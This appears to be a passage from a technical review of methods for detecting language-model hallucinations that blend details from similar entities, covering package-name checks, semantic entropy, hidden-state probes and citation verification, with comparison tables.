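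Raj and Sahu's classifier did no better than a hand-written rule based on its two main features, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link. Neither feature is very reliable, because PyPI's public data usually shows no maintainers even for sound projects, and a new package may not have a GitHub link yet. Raj and Sahu warn that their system will flag legitimate packages for months after the packages are published.

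These checks work poorly when a blended name belongs to an established package. `express-mongoose` combines two familiar names, but it exists and has a copyright notice from 2011, so checking the package's existence and age would not flag it. A joint check for code would have to search the package for the functions, options and files that the program uses. It would catch the false `react-codeshift` command even now that the name is registered, provided that the placeholder package lacks the file the command refers to.

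### Disagreement between samples

For many facts there is no convenient record, so researchers also look for signs of doubt in the model's own answers. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The model answers the same question several times, and a program groups answers that mean the same thing. If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of answers with meaning *c*, the entropy is

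$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a user asks a model ten times when the fictional chemist Anna Berg was born. She was born in 1901, and a painter with the same name was born in 1930. Grouping the model's answers by meaning matters because "in 1901" and "the year was 1901" are different strings but the same answer.

| Ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 1901 every time | 0 |
| 1930 every time | 0 |
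| 1901 five times, 1930 five times | 0.69 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |

The method detects a model that switches between the two women or answers at random. It can't detect a model that gives the painter's year every time, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones. The blend could recur because the painter's year always gets the highest score, or because the training text contained the mistake. Spracklen and colleagues found that invented package names often recur too.

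In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated wrong answers that depend strongly on the subject's name from those that do not. They call the first kind associated. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is an associated error because the model has learned a real connection between Obama and Chicago, but it is the wrong one for the question. If a model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston and says that she was born in Portland, the error is unassociated.

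Studies of these detection methods report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers, so the number of false alarms also depends on the threshold the user sets.

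With five samples per question, disagreement among the samples separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.84 in both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but the AUROC was only 0.62 for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues did not test namesakes, but a blend of two people with the same name would probably behave more like an associated error, because the shared name leads to both sets of facts.

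Running a model several times helps to find citations that it has made up. Naser could confirm 28.6 percent of the citations that a model gave in only one of three runs, and 88.9 percent of those it gave in at least two. Agreement between models was stronger evidence. Naser confirmed 16.5 percent of the titles that only one model gave, and 95.6 percent of those that three or more gave. But Naser's scoring can confirm a citation that combines a real title with authors from another paper, so some of the confirmed citations may be repeated blends.

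Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models are related. Raj and Sahu took 85 coding tasks on which Llama-3.1-8B had repeatedly produced flagged packages and gave them to the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which produced code without a flag for only 14. Some of the flags were false alarms, but the two models also invented many of the same package names.

Naser also trained a classifier to detect false citations by their form, using features such as title length and the number of authors. It reached an AUROC of 0.88, and 0.83 on average for models it had not seen in training. It relies on false citations looking different from real ones. For example, only 5 percent of the false citations contained "et al.", compared with 22 percent of the real ones. A blend that borrows a complete author list would not differ in this way.

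To predict overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues instead removed words from the question and checked whether the answer changed. Asking for each detail separately and in several wordings could likewise show whether 1930 is a stable answer or depends on one phrasing. But these tests would miss a blend that the model repeats under every wording.

### Do hidden states show truth or recall?

Cheang and colleagues also tested whether a model's hidden states contain warning signs that don't appear in its answers. They asked two open models 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. Llama-3-8B answered 3,506 correctly.

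To classify the errors, the researchers blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's name. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, they labelled the error "associated". Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The researchers then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC for the best probe, which read the last token's hidden state, and for the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

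| Method | Model | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Llama | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe | Mistral | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer's probability | Llama | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Answer's probability | Mistral | 0.46 | 0.89 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true. In an associated error, the subject's name activates real stored knowledge, which passes through the same layers as in a correct answer. In an unassociated error, the model makes less use of the name. At one threshold, a detector caught 87 percent of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8 percent of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60 percent and wrongly flagged 32 percent.

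The researchers defined associated errors by their similarity to correct answers, which explains part of this result, as they acknowledge in the case of attention. But changing the hidden states over the name or at the last token also affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways, so the definition doesn't explain all of the overlap.

The same overlap may make it hard to train a model to leave out only the wrong facts when it mixes up familiar people. After the researchers trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors, it declined 82 percent of new questions of that kind, 28 percent of questions that led to associated errors, and 29.5 percent of questions it had answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that led to such errors only to 33 percent.

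The argument does not cover every kind of detection. Cheang and colleagues studied short completions from two open models and did not test reasoning models or ask models to state their confidence. Their questions also required the models to recall facts. When the prompt supplies the facts instead, a hidden state may contain the right answer in a form that a probe can compare with the output.

### When the right binding is still readable

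In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli and colleagues tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a list of eight entities, each with a randomly chosen task, followed by 64 random tokens as a distraction and then a question about one entity's task.

For each model, the researchers trained a probe to read the right task from the hidden state at the end of the question. They ran 600 trials with each of three random seeds. For each seed, they used 200 trials to train the probe and 200 to select the layer to read, and reported results only on the remaining 200.

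When a model gave the wrong task, the probe still identified the right one about 32 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing among the eight tasks in the prompt. The gain was 19.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.1 to 29.6. This average covers 14 models, because two made too few mistakes to measure. The probe was right on 65 percent of OPT-1.3B's errors but did no better than chance for the weakest models.

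A probe might succeed by detecting only which tasks were in the prompt or which came last. To rule that out, the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each entity in turn. The probe's answer changed with the entity and beat the baseline in 15 of the 16 models, by an average of 0.371. The hidden state therefore contained information about the particular binding, even when the output was wrong.

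This information can expose an error if the probe and the model disagree. The researchers gave each answer the score

$$c = \begin{cases} +\text{probe confidence} & \text{if the probe and the model agree} \\ -\text{probe confidence} & \text{if they disagree} \end{cases}$$

If the probe assigns 0.8 to "paint", the score is +0.8 when the model answers "paint" and −0.8, a strong warning of an error, when it answers "sweep". The table compares this score with other ways of detecting errors.

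| Compared with | Average gain in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Agreement among 16 sampled answers | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and needs no probe. Because the last interval includes zero, the study does not show that the probe is better. The probe's confidence alone also improved on the model's by only 0.003. The probe may be confident in the right answer on a trial where the model gave the wrong one, so the useful signal is disagreement between the probe and the model.

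Ravulapalli and colleagues then used the probe to correct the answers of eight models on lists of six pairs. When the probe and the model gave different answers, they shifted the hidden state away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. They gave the system no information about which answer was right. Accuracy rose in every model, by 0.168 on average, with an interval of 0.066 to 0.280. It rose from 0.323 to 0.752 in Pythia-1.4B, but by only 0.007 in Qwen2.5-14B, which was already right 89 percent of the time.

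Shifts of the same size in random directions corrected far fewer errors, so the direction mattered. The method also changed 3 to 36 percent of the answers that had been correct, depending on the model. In this part of the study, the researchers considered only the six tasks in the prompt, so in every error the method corrected, the model had given an entity another entity's task.

The researchers caution that the task is artificial and each answer is one token long, and they have not yet tested the method on ordinary text. The method needs access to hidden states and works only where the probe can read the binding. When a later instruction in the prompt changed an entity's task, the probe's accuracy on the model's errors was close to the baseline. In a separate replication, steering at a fixed layer also did little for four small models outside the Pythia family.

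These findings are compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues. Ravulapalli's team trained its probe to read one particular answer from a known set of 25 tasks, not to judge truth in general. A similar probe for Anna Berg's birth year would have to read "1901" from the hidden state while the model wrote "1930". Nobody seems to have tested such a probe on blends of stored facts.

### Probes that flag entities as the model writes

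A practical detector also has to work on long answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag names, dates and citations while a model was writing them. For a token with hidden state *h*, the probe estimates the probability of an error as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *w* and *b* are learned and σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. A name's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, since an error in "born in 2002" might be only in the last digits.

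On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, this simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also fine-tuned small components added to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted for long text, reached 0.71 and is much slower because it needs many extra samples.

The quality of the probes is limited by the quality of their training labels. Claude 4 Sonnet produced these labels by searching the web for each entity and marking it as supported or not. Its labels matched a person's in 84 percent of 50 cases. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, it caught 80.6 percent of them but also flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities.

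Obeso and colleagues do not report results for blends separately, so high average scores could hide failures on them. A borrowed birth year is harder to detect than a made-up name because the year is real and the model may be recalling it fluently. In the data from Cheang and colleagues, 84 percent of Llama's errors were unassociated, so a detector could score well overall while missing most of the associated ones.

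*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small neural networks used as probes detect errors in individual tokens better than linear probes do. They may extract more information from the hidden state, but they would still struggle to tell a correct fact from a borrowed one if the hidden state represents both similarly.

Detecting blended citations may require a separate probe for each field, such as title or author. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, studied 108,000 references from nine models and found that author names were wrong far more often than other fields. A probe trained to detect errors in one field was close to useless on the others. In Qwen2.5-32B, they also found a small set of neurons linked to errors in particular fields. Strengthening those neurons caused more errors, and suppressing them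 improved accuracy. Even with separate probes, a detector might miss a citation whose title and authors were both recalled well but came from different papers.

### Which method suits which blend

The choice depends mainly on where the borrowed detail came from and whether a reliable record exists.

| Kind of blend | Most suitable check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Citation with fields from several papers | Compare every field with one complete record | Missing records and multiple versions |
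| Package name that nobody has registered | Registry lookup | Loading names that differ from installation names |
| Package name that happens to exist | Compare the code with the package's contents | No tested tool among those described here |
| People mixed up from documents in the prompt | Group the claims by person and check each group against one source, as D-FActScore does | Misses whole-item swaps |
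| Binding error in a model with accessible hidden states | Predictive entropy, or disagreement between a probe and the output | Evidence only from artificial tasks |
| Stored facts, with an answer that varies | Repeated sampling | Cost, and blends that recur |
| Stored facts, with the same wrong answer every time | An outside record | None may exist |

Repeated sampling and probes are still useful for deciding which details to look up first, since looking up every detail in a long answer is slow. But a low warning score is not a good reason to skip the lookup when a question involves namesakes or very similar items. If no record shows which one a detail belongs to, leaving the detail out is safer.
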